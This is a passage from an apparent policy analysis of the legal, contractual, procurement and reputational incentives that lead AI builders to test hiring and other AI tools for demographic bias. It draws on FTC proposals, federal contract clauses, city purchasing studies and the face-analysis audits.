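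In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that companies have advertised their AI systems, explicitly or by implication, as aiming for the most accurate and useful output possible. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may have deceived its customers, because they get a different product from the one they expected. The FTC does not accept compliance with a state law such as Colorado's as an excuse. A company can avoid the problem by disclosing its aims, but a disclosure buried in the terms of service isn't enough. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception.

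The proposal is relevant to companies that build on AI models as well as to those that develop them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a company that further trains a leading model for its customers could face enforcement even if it can't control many features of the original. The law firm also asks whether it would be enough to tell users that outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law, a question the proposal leaves open.

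EPIC replied that obeying the law can't be deceptive, because a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey it and expects not to face illegal discrimination. It argued that biased decisions are themselves likely to be unfair under the FTC Act. People can lose jobs or homes because of them, and applicants can't avoid the harm because they don't choose the software. EPIC also noted that the FTC had faulted the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for failing to test the accuracy of its facial-recognition system. It asked the commission to withdraw the proposal.

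The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of heavy regulation, asked for a substantial revision instead. It prefers uniform national rules to a patchwork of state laws, but it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. A company could comply with both by being open about what its system does. ICLE found little basis for the claim that companies promise accuracy, since the major providers warn users about errors. It also argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a chatbot says.

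ICLE's free-speech argument is stronger for a chatbot that discusses history than for a CV screener that returns a number to an employer, but its disclosure argument applies to both. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, similarly concludes that the legal theory covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. Moriarty, who advised the FTC under its previous leadership, adds that the commission once refused to treat pure silence about a product as deceptive, which could make cases based on implied promises harder to win.

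Most bias fixes for hiring tools should be easy to reconcile with the proposal. If an embedder lowers a CV's score because of a Black-associated name, removing that effect makes the score a better measure of the applicant's qualifications. The risk is greater if a builder secretly adds points for one group while telling employers that its tool ranks purely by merit. Doing so could also violate Title VII. Testing doesn't change a tool's outputs, so the proposal gives companies little reason to avoid it.

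The FTC's Federal Register notice was still labeled "proposed" at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, and the agency does not seem to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final policy statement would only describe how the FTC intends to apply existing law, and the courts have not yet tested its claim that the FTC Act can override a law like Colorado's.

### How a bias test becomes evidence

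In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. If older applicants sued a company over its CV screener, any report showing that the screener passes over older people would be among the first documents their lawyers requested. The report could help them show a disparity, and its date would show when the company knew about it.

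Knowing about a disparity can also increase the damages an employer owes if it loses in court. Under the federal age-discrimination statute, a court can double the back pay if the employer knew that it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded the possibility. An employer that found a large disparity and carried on would have trouble denying this. Applicants might also use an ignored report to argue that the employer had come to want the result, which would support a claim of intentional discrimination.

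Companies can keep some tests confidential through legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. A builder can therefore have its lawyers commission the test and explain what the results mean for its legal position. Routine testing by engineers choosing a model is much less likely to qualify, because its main purpose is commercial. Copying a lawyer on a report is not enough to make it privileged.

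Another limit is that privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A lawyer's memo about a disparity may stay secret while the company still has to hand over the records of who applied and who advanced. An expert for the applicants could use those records to calculate the impact ratio.

Secrecy also makes the test less useful. A builder will probably lose the privilege if it sends a privileged report to prospective customers or uses the results in its defence. Workday says that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. To prove that in court, it would have to let the other side examine the tests. A company relying on California's rule about anti-bias testing would have to do the same.

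The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes the results of a lender's voluntary self-test privileged if the lender takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation it finds. The privilege covers tests that create new data, such as sending testers who pose as borrowers, but not an analysis of existing loan files. A correspondence audit of a lending model might well qualify. Title VII has no equivalent for hiring, and federal courts have mostly refused to create a general privilege for companies that examine their own conduct.

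### When ignorance looks cheaper

An invented example shows how these incentives can work against testing. A builder about to launch a CV screener thinks there is a 25% chance that it is seriously biased. A test costs $40,000 and a repair costs $80,000. If the product is biased and the builder never tests it, the builder has a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit that costs $5 million. If the builder finds the bias and leaves it in, the chance of losing rises to 4% and the cost to $8 million, because the applicants have better evidence and can show that the builder knew.

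| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.25 × 0.02 × $5,000,000 | $25,000 |
| Test, and repair any bias | $40,000 + 0.25 × $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Test, and leave any bias in | $40,000 + 0.25 × 0.04 × $8,000,000 | $120,000 |

Not testing is the cheapest choice. Testing the screener and then not repairing it is the most expensive, so a manager who doubts that the company would approve an $80,000 repair has a reason not to ask for the test. The calculation includes only the builder's costs. If the screener unfairly kept a thousand people from being hired, their lost wages would affect the calculation only through the small chance of a successful lawsuit.

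Testing and repairing costs less than not testing once the chance of losing a lawsuit over an untested, biased product exceeds 4.8% ($60,000 divided by 0.25 × $5,000,000). California's rules tend to raise that chance by letting a court consider a lack of testing. If they raised it from 2% to 5%, not testing would cost $62,500, slightly more than testing and repairing. A federal retreat that makes lawsuits rarer tends to lower the chance.

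The case for testing is weaker for a product already on the market, because a repair can't undo earlier rejections. Suppose the test report makes the builder one percentage point more likely to lose a separate $5 million claim over past applicants. That adds 0.25 × 0.01 × $5,000,000, or $12,500, to the cost of testing and repairing, and raises the break-even chance to 5.8%. A builder therefore has the most to gain from testing before launch, when the product hasn't yet harmed anyone.

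The example leaves out the value of a good result. In three cases out of four, the test finds no serious bias, which gives the builder evidence against an unfounded claim. The example also treats the builder as indifferent to risk. A small company that would go bankrupt over a $5 million judgment might pay $60,000 to avoid even a slim chance of one. Or the threat of a huge judgment might deter it less, because it could never pay more than it owns.

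### Caps, indemnities and insurance

Contracts determine which company pays for losses, and so which has the strongest reason to test. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A seller can also take on more liability by giving an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's losses.

Suppose an employer pays a builder $100,000 a year for a CV screener, and the builder pays a model developer $30,000 a year for the language model inside it. Applicants sue the employer and win $1 million. If each company can recover its loss from its supplier up to a cap of one year's fees, the employer gets $100,000 back from the builder, which gets $30,000 back from the developer.

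| Contract terms | Employer bears | Builder bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both suppliers cap their liability at a year's fees | $900,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Builder indemnifies the employer with no cap | $0 | $970,000 | $30,000 |

With caps, the builder bears only 7% of the loss even though it chose the model. The employer would bear the whole loss without a contract term that lets it recover some of it, because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that Title VII gives a company no right to make others contribute to what it owes.

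*Mobley* could change this division. A cap binds only the companies that signed the contract, not rejected applicants. If applicants could sue the builder directly and won $1 million, the builder would recover $30,000 from the developer and bear the other $970,000, just as it would with an uncapped indemnity. Builders might respond by asking employers to indemnify them instead, but Colorado's new act limits that by voiding contract terms that indemnify a party for its own violations, according to Mondaq.

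Developers also use their terms to make customers responsible for checking outputs. In examples that ICLE collected, OpenAI tells users in its terms to evaluate outputs for "accuracy and appropriateness", and Anthropic tells users in its consumer terms to confirm outputs independently before relying on them. Such terms can help a developer resist a claim from a builder that never tested its product, but they don't help the builder find out which model is less biased.

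Insurance can weaken the incentive to test, because it spreads the cost of a judgment over everyone who pays premiums. Employers can buy cover for discrimination claims. Software companies can buy cover for errors in their products, but it may exclude employment discrimination, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. A software company without cover has more reason to test for bias because it would have to pay a judgment itself.

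Insurance policies also commonly exclude claims over problems the customer knew about before the cover began. A builder that found bias in March and renewed its policy in June might have to report the finding, pay more, or lose cover for any lawsuit that followed, while one that never tested would have nothing to report. Insurers could reverse this incentive not to test by requiring a test before selling a policy and covering any bias the test missed, but they would first need a way to tell a good test from a bad one.

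## What purchasers ask about bias before they buy

Like insurers, buyers of AI software can demand a bias test before they sign a contract, but they may struggle to judge the test's quality. The demand can still give developers a more immediate reason to test than a possible lawsuit, because they may lose the sale if they have no acceptable answer.

### Where a bias result can decide a sale

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about how they buy AI. A full purchase starts with a request for proposals, in which the city describes what it needs and lists its questions. Vendors answer in writing, staff score the answers, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. Someone may later check how well the product works.

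Vendors often didn't volunteer even basic information about their systems, so bias usually came up only if the city asked about it. One team bought a chatbot without ever discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

A good bias result could win a sale at the scoring stage. In one city, a panel of ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then chose three vendors for live demonstrations. Suppose a city used that scale for five criteria, one of them bias. Vendor A gets 50 points on the other four and vendor B gets 46. If A scores 5 on bias and B scores 10, B wins by 56 to 55. If bias made up only a third of the fifth criterion, and the vendors tied on the rest of it, B's advantage would shrink from 5 points to about 1.7 and A would win.

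A city can also make evidence a condition of buying. One IT director, whose city requires a review of AI purchases, turned down a vendor because it withheld basic information about its model's performance as "proprietary". If the vendor had disclosed poor results, the city might have found it harder to decide, because even employees who knew what to ask struggled to say what accuracy or error rate was acceptable.

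A city can ask the vendor to indemnify it against bias lawsuits, and can reserve the right to audit the product in the contract. But vendors kept some systems behind a paywall, so cities had to sign before they could use them, and three employees later regretted terms they had agreed to before harms surfaced. Guey and colleagues argue for testing police dispatch models before purchase, which a city could do only if the vendor allowed a trial.

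Cities often had to check products themselves after buying them. The vendor of one city's gunshot-detection system provided no performance results and no advice on how to measure performance, so the staff devised their own measures. Four of the employees interviewed had evaluated products themselves, while seven thought evaluation was the vendor's job.

Many purchases skip most of these steps. Staff can often buy cheap software with a city purchasing card, accept it as a donation, or join a contract that another government has negotiated. Vendors also add AI features to products a city already uses. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches city governments without a formal competition, so most vendors would never see even a well-designed bias question.

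### The federal memorandum M-26-04

The US federal government has far more buying power than a city. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order's example is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

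The White House budget director set out how agencies should apply the order in a memorandum numbered M-26-04: Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to request at least four things from any vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable-use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
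- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A card may include demographic bias results, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 does, but the memorandum doesn't require them. Vendors can therefore meet the minimum without testing for demographic bias.

Agencies may ask for more, for example if the public will use the model. The optional items include the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, scores on bias benchmarks, the standing instructions that steer the model's answers, and tools for comparing the outputs of several models. An agency could use such a tool to put the same prompts to every model on offer. The memorandum sets no common prompts or pass mark, though, so two agencies could compare the same models and reach different conclusions.

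By default, agencies use vendors' answers only to decide whether a model complies. They can also use the answers to rank bids, but only if the solicitation (the document inviting bids) lists them among the criteria. Otherwise, a vendor with excellent bias results has no advantage over one that barely qualifies.

Agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that cooperates can expect to keep the contract, so the threat of termination gives it more reason to fix problems the agency finds than to look for them itself. The wording may also make a false answer more costly, because under the False Claims Act a contractor that knowingly misleads the government about something material to payment can owe triple damages.

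The rules apply to new solicitations, and agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, before any extension. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. A builder that expects to take several years to recover the cost of a testing programme can't count on this demand lasting that long.

### Demand for tests of political bias

M-26-04 mainly creates demand for tests of political bias. One method it gives as an example is comparing a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut, then the best case for a tax rise, and check whether the model argues one side more fully. A model could pass this test and still favour CVs with white-associated names, because the test doesn't check how the model treats job applicants.

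The mandatory rules don't cover embedders, because the order defines a language model as one that generates text. Agencies can extend the rules to other kinds of AI. Unless they do, a vendor could sell a federal agency a CV search tool built on an embedder without having to answer any of these questions.

The order could discourage vendors from advertising their work on racial bias, since the buyer has called DEI a dogma. But M-26-04 does not forbid demographic tests, and a vendor that has built software to run thousands of paired political prompts could also use it to run pairs of CVs with different names at little extra cost.

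The Energy Department requires demographic tests as well. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells its buyers to put a clause in AI contracts under which the vendor must test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". Bias can affect the sale at several points:

- Bidders must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias.
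- The criteria for choosing a winner should cover the bidder's ability to reduce risks.
- The system must go through validation for bias and accuracy before anyone uses it.
- The vendor must check every year that the system still complies.

If a vendor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment and record the failure in its evaluation of the vendor's performance. Federal agencies consult these evaluations when they award contracts, so the vendor could lose later sales elsewhere.

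The clause is less clear about who writes the tests, which it describes as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". The department sees summary results only if it requests them. The policy also excludes, for now, the management contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

### The General Services Administration's contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, so its terms reach many vendors. In March 2026, it released the first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which covered every contract for AI capabilities. A June revision would require contractors to ensure that a language model was "developed and monitored" in line with the unbiased AI principles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues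 Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

The government argues that agencies need reliable answers, free from what Vought calls "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". An agency can't see how a developer trained a model, so without contract terms it would have little right to information and no clear remedy if the model were slanted.

The civil-liberties groups EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked GSA to remove the principles (EPIC, 2026). They argued that the requirement was technically infeasible because the draft never explained how to build or measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy". The draft also let the government use its own benchmarks to judge compliance, and the groups warned that an administration could use that discretion to press developers to change their models for political reasons. A contractor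 judged noncompliant could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticized the June draft, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The software trade association BSA asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed standards written for the government. A vendor can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, or tell other customers how its product would score. But a buyer has a reason to keep some questions secret, because vendors could otherwise adjust their models to those questions without reducing bias elsewhere.

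GSA issued the final terms at the end of September 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that they drop the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. This wording would allow agencies to test for demographic bias, but they have no duty to do so.

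A GSA spokesperson said the changes reduced duplicate compliance work and made contractors' obligations clearer. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that critics were partly satisfied. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement-law scholar quoted in the title, said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected far fewer harmful effects but thought an official could still use the broad wording to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

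Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in the model's output. As with insurance, a contractor that never tests may have nothing to report, unless users or the government notice the increase. The duty would create a stronger incentive if the contract also required a test after each update.

The terms took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its standard buying rules without first completing a formal rulemaking. They remain in force until GSA withdraws them or adds them to its regulations. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add them in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts open to many agencies.

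### Questionnaires for cities, employers and hospitals

The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, publishes a form for local governments called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions for vendors cover matters such as training data, performance and the steps a vendor has taken to make its system fair. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms.

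*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms and drew on interviews with 19 vendors and public employees. Twenty-one of the forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the reported results came from publicly available test data. One vendor wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another answered the performance question with a claimed saving in report-writing time.

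An overall accuracy score like 90% can hide bias. Suppose two vendors each test a chatbot on 9,000 questions from native English speakers and 1,000 from people still learning English.

| | Native speakers | Learners | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 90% correct | 90% correct | 90% correct |
| Vendor B | 92% correct | 72% correct | 90% correct |

Both vendors could truthfully write "90% accuracy" on the form. A city would have to ask for each group's results separately to learn that vendor B serves learners much worse.

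Vendors have little reason to give a fuller answer. Several told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form as a chance to show what set their product apart, and some feared that competitors would read their answers. Vendors must complete the form to join the coalition, but a vague answer can be enough because the coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete, not that they are accurate or technically sound.

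Kuehnert and colleagues still see some value in the form as a way to start a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could then ask who does the reviewing, what they look for, and how often they overrule the system. This works only if someone at the city has the time and knowledge to ask, and if the vendor wants the sale enough to answer.

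In December 2021 the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large employers whose members included Walmart, IBM and General Motors, released 55 questions about bias for vendors of hiring software, along with a scoring system. A vendor has more business to lose by ignoring Walmart than by ignoring a small city. But because the system scores vendors' descriptions of their own tests, it can reward a well-written answer, and two vendors with very different tests can earn the same score.

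Regulators have tried to standardise what vendors tell buyers. An American health rule adopted in 2024 required makers of certified health-record software to give users a fixed list of facts about built-in predictive tools, including how the developer had tried to make them fair and how they scored on measures of fairness. The health department proposed removing these requirements in December 2025. The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires its makers to give buyers instructions that include, where appropriate, how the software performs for specific groups. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this duty from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. A fixed list makes missing answers easy to spot, but the answers are comparable only if vendors also use the same test cases.

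### How much leverage buyers have

Interviews by Johnson and colleagues suggest that vendors often refuse requests for information, even from large cities. Three employees said vendors had denied requests for accuracy figures broken down by measures such as demographic group, and all three worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents. Vendors often justified refusals by claiming the information was their intellectual property. Some vendors were more open, including one that described the limits of its autonomous drones. The city then avoided using them where they were inaccurate.

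Leverage also depended on whether reviewers could stop a purchase. The IT director who rejected the vendor with "proprietary" performance data had that authority. In other cities, reviewers could only object, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A vendor that knows reviewers can't block a sale can ignore their questions and focus on the department that wants the product.

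Small purchases give a buyer almost no bargaining power. One city's trial of a generative AI tool cost it $5, and no vendor would pay for a bias test to win a sale of that size. Cities that buy cheap tools without negotiating also have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The federal government can insist on its own terms, and GSA's clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, when cities were only beginning to write rules for AI, and the sample leaned towards large cities. The researchers did not interview vendors, who might have explained some refusals differently. For example, a vendor that builds on another company's model may not have the information the city wants.

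### What resellers can and cannot answer

Vought acknowledges that agencies often buy language models through resellers or as part of a larger product, and that what the seller can tell them depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Vendors who built on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe training data they had never seen. Some used the form to explain where their responsibility ended.

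GSA's final terms may not close that gap, because they pass obligations down to subcontractors only if those companies handle government data. If a builder runs an openly released model on its own computers, the model's developer handles no government data, so it probably has no obligations to the buyer. The builder must make its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, but it can't force a developer with which it has no contract to answer questions about bias.

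A reseller that doesn't know what data a model was trained on can reasonably leave that question blank, but it has little excuse for lacking bias results, because testing for bias doesn't require access to the training data. For example, the builder of a CV screener can run 1,000 pairs of CVs through the finished product and count who advances. Buyers could make missing bias tests harder to hide by asking separately what the developer has disclosed and what the seller has measured.

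Sellers also know what changes they have made to another company's model, such as added instructions, filters or further training, all of which can change its bias. Both M-26-04's optional list and the Energy Department's clause cover these changes. Agencies may also ask about changes made to comply with any non-federal government's rules. Those could include a fix made to satisfy a state's discrimination law, and such a fix might also attract attention under the FTC's proposed policy.

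### What would make the answers comparable

Differing forms make testing more expensive for vendors and harder for buyers to interpret. The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance provides standard wording for solicitations and contracts, but Harper reports that each part of the department may adapt it. Most cities in Johnson and colleagues' study likewise planned to use only parts of GovAI's templates.

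In a hypothetical case, a builder bids for 20 contracts a year, each worth $50,000 in profit, and good bias evidence raises its chance of winning each one from 20% to 25%. The evidence is worth 20 × 0.05 × $50,000, or $50,000 a year. That would pay for a $40,000 test if all 20 buyers accepted the same one. If they insisted on four different tests at that price, the builder would have to spend $160,000 for the same gain, and would make more money by giving vague answers and losing the extra sales.

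To get comparable answers, buyers would have to agree on the test cases and how to report the results. At a minimum, each vendor would name the exact model version and settings, give results for each group with the number of cases and a margin of error, and say who ran the test. For hiring tools, buyers would also have to fix the share of applicants who advance, because the impact ratio depends on it. Some vendors suggested to Kuehnert and colleagues that the form offer standard choices for widely used models. That would at least let a city see when two competing products use the same model.

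City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they would like a third party to vet products for them. Vendors would soon learn to do well on a fixed set of public test cases, so an independent tester could keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, while publishing the method and a few examples. A pass-or-fail certificate would make buying easier, but a city couldn't use it to find out which of two passing products was less biased.

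Even a good common test can't reproduce every buyer's job adverts, customers or cut-offs, so a city could use it to choose two or three finalists, then ask each for a short trial on the city's own cases before signing. If 40 members of the GovAI Coalition each contributed $1,000, they could pay for a $40,000 common test that none of them would be likely to buy alone.

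## How public exposure of bias affects companies

Journalists, academics and ordinary users can publish evidence of bias at any time, whereas a purchasing department can ask about it only when it is about to buy something. A company named in such a report may lose customers or its share price may fall, in addition to any revenue it already loses by serving some customers badly. This threat gives a company a reason to test only if someone is likely to detect the bias and trace it to that company, and if customers or investors would then react strongly enough to make fixing the bias worthwhile.

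Each of these conditions lowers the expected cost of a scandal. Suppose a CV screener is biased, an outsider has a 10% chance of discovering it, half of these discoveries lead to a story that names the builder, and being named costs the builder $1 million. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.50 × $1,000,000, or $50,000, well below the $120,000 cost of testing and repair in the earlier legal example. If regular outside audits raised the chance of discovery to 30%, the expected loss would be $150,000, and testing and repairing the screener would be cheaper.

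### Face-analysis companies named in an audit

The main evidence that public exposure leads companies to fix biased products comes from tests of software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products of this kind that IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii sold to other companies for use in their own software. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of people with lighter and darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results privately to the companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

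Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
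| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released a new version within 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii within about 190. The new versions also lowered the three companies' overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so a customer who tested the products mainly on them would have noticed nothing wrong.

Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once increased the pressure, because a company that did nothing would look worse as soon as a rival improved. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it influenced them, although either company may already have been working on an update.

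The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their products on the same photographs in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. The choice of companies also weakens the comparison, because the researchers picked Amazon for promoting its software to police and Kairos for responding publicly to the first audit. According to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, the head of Kairos said the research inspired a new algorithm that the company released in October 2018. If audits also push unnamed companies to improve, comparing named with unnamed companies will understate the audits' effect.

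The test covered only one task, guessing someone's sex. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in its *Note to Press* (2019) that the evidence did not support the headlines about the retest, because this task is different from recognising who someone is. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, and it also found large racial differences. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A company that fixed the product named in the headlines could still be selling another with a similar problem.

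A company can also dispute the size of the problem by measuring it differently. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, far below the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only guesses its software made with at least 99% confidence. A developer whose product used every guess would have had a much higher error rate than IBM reported.

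IBM's effort to reduce bias in its face recognition led to a separate controversy. To make its training data more varied, it collected photographs that people had posted on Flickr without knowing that a company would use them for face recognition. In June 2020, after large protests over racial justice, IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon paused sales to police. By then the companies were under pressure over police use of the technology as well as its accuracy.

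### Named tests of language models

Researchers now routinely name the language models they test, but nobody seems to have checked whether named models improve faster than others, as the face-analysis experiment did. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white men, and later found no clear racial or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI might have reduced the bias because of public criticism, or changes made for other reasons might have removed it. Developers release new models so often that an improvement after an audit is weak evidence that the audit caused it.

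A better experiment would test twenty models, publish the results for ten chosen at random, and test the successors of all twenty a year later. If the named models improved more, publicity would be the likely reason. The researchers would have to keep their test cases secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them. They would also have to withhold the other ten results for a year, which would be hard to justify if one of those models were badly biased.

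Bias in language models can also be harder to notice than a misclassified face, because when a CV screener rejects a woman, she doesn't see how it would have treated a man with the same CV.

The public may not care most about the largest disparities that researchers find. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. They searched for situations where the groups behaved differently, then asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved a review. Participants gave more weight to high stakes and to whether every simulated member of a group made the same choice than to the size of the disparity.

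Participants also accepted some stereotypes because they found them believable. In one case, simulated women were more likely than simulated men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another thought it was realistic. The researchers had told participants that the difference was statistically significant, so people who came across such behaviour without being told this would probably be even less likely to report it. A company worried only about its reputation might therefore look for a few shocking outputs and ignore a ten-percentage-point gap in interview rates between demographic groups.

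### The builder's brand and the developer's model

Users mostly see the brand on the product. If a shop's chatbot gives a condescending answer, the customer sees the shop's name and probably doesn't know which company built the chatbot or whose language model it runs on. Similarly, a rejected job applicant sees only the employer's name.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. In one category, people encountered an AI system only because they were doing something else, such as applying for a job. In 25% of those incidents, one organisation developed the system and another used it, and in another 32% nobody could identify the developer.

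When journalists asked for an explanation, companies often blamed someone else. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under the names of invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. When a tool for predicting sepsis made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that hospitals could adjust the tool themselves. The company that builds a chatbot and the developer of the underlying model could likewise blame each other for its bias, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was right.

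Richards and colleagues found no recorded response from a responsible company in incidents where a business or individual had used a large technology company's language model. In one example, the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned *Nothing, Forever*, an AI-written comedy show, over transphobic and homophobic dialogue, but the ban did not apply to the developer of the model that wrote it.

The database does not reliably show how often companies respond. It depends mainly on English-language news, and its editors only began recording responses in 2023. Of the 163 reports they labelled as responses, just five were official statements that a developer or user of the system volunteered. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, legislators and other people, or comments that companies gave when asked. Companies may also have fixed some products without announcing it.

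Two cases involving Microsoft suggest that companies respond more seriously when they harm an organisation, though they are too few to establish a pattern. Microsoft began a formal investigation within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation, whereas after its chatbot Tay posted racist and sexist messages in 2016, it published a blog post promising to learn from the experience.

Misplaced blame weakens the model developer's incentive most. If bias in one model causes minor embarrassment for 50 companies that build products on it, the public may see 50 unrelated stories, and the developer may never face a scandal large enough to justify fixing the model. An audit that names the model can help the public link these cases, but people still need to know which products use it. Builders could help by disclosing their models, although this also lets critics connect them with any bad result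 for those models.

The public can also blame a company for bias that isn't there. In 2019, users of the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, complained that it gave men much higher credit limits than their wives. New York's financial regulator investigated and eventually found no evidence of gender discrimination. A company with a recent, credible bias test could answer such an accusation much sooner.

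### Whether people are less angry at an algorithm

Discrimination by software may also provoke less anger than the same discrimination by a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a fictional company that hired almost no women as software engineers. Half the participants read that a human recruiter had given women lower ratings, and half read that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.4 among those who read about the recruiter and 61.1 among those who read about the algorithm.

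Participants were less likely to think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The result from the first 240 participants was not statistically significant, so the researchers publicly registered a plan to recruit more, for a total of about 800. Adding participants after seeing a result can produce false positives, but five further experiments, covering discrimination by race, age and sex, also found less outrage at algorithms. In the largest, with 1,503 people in Britain, the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

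In other experiments, people were less likely to hold a company responsible, or to find it legally liable, when an algorithm discriminated. They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm reduced gender inequality, so a fair product does less to improve the company's reputation. Outrage increased when participants learned that the algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexism. A biased product may therefore do more harm to a company with a bad record than to one with a good reputation.

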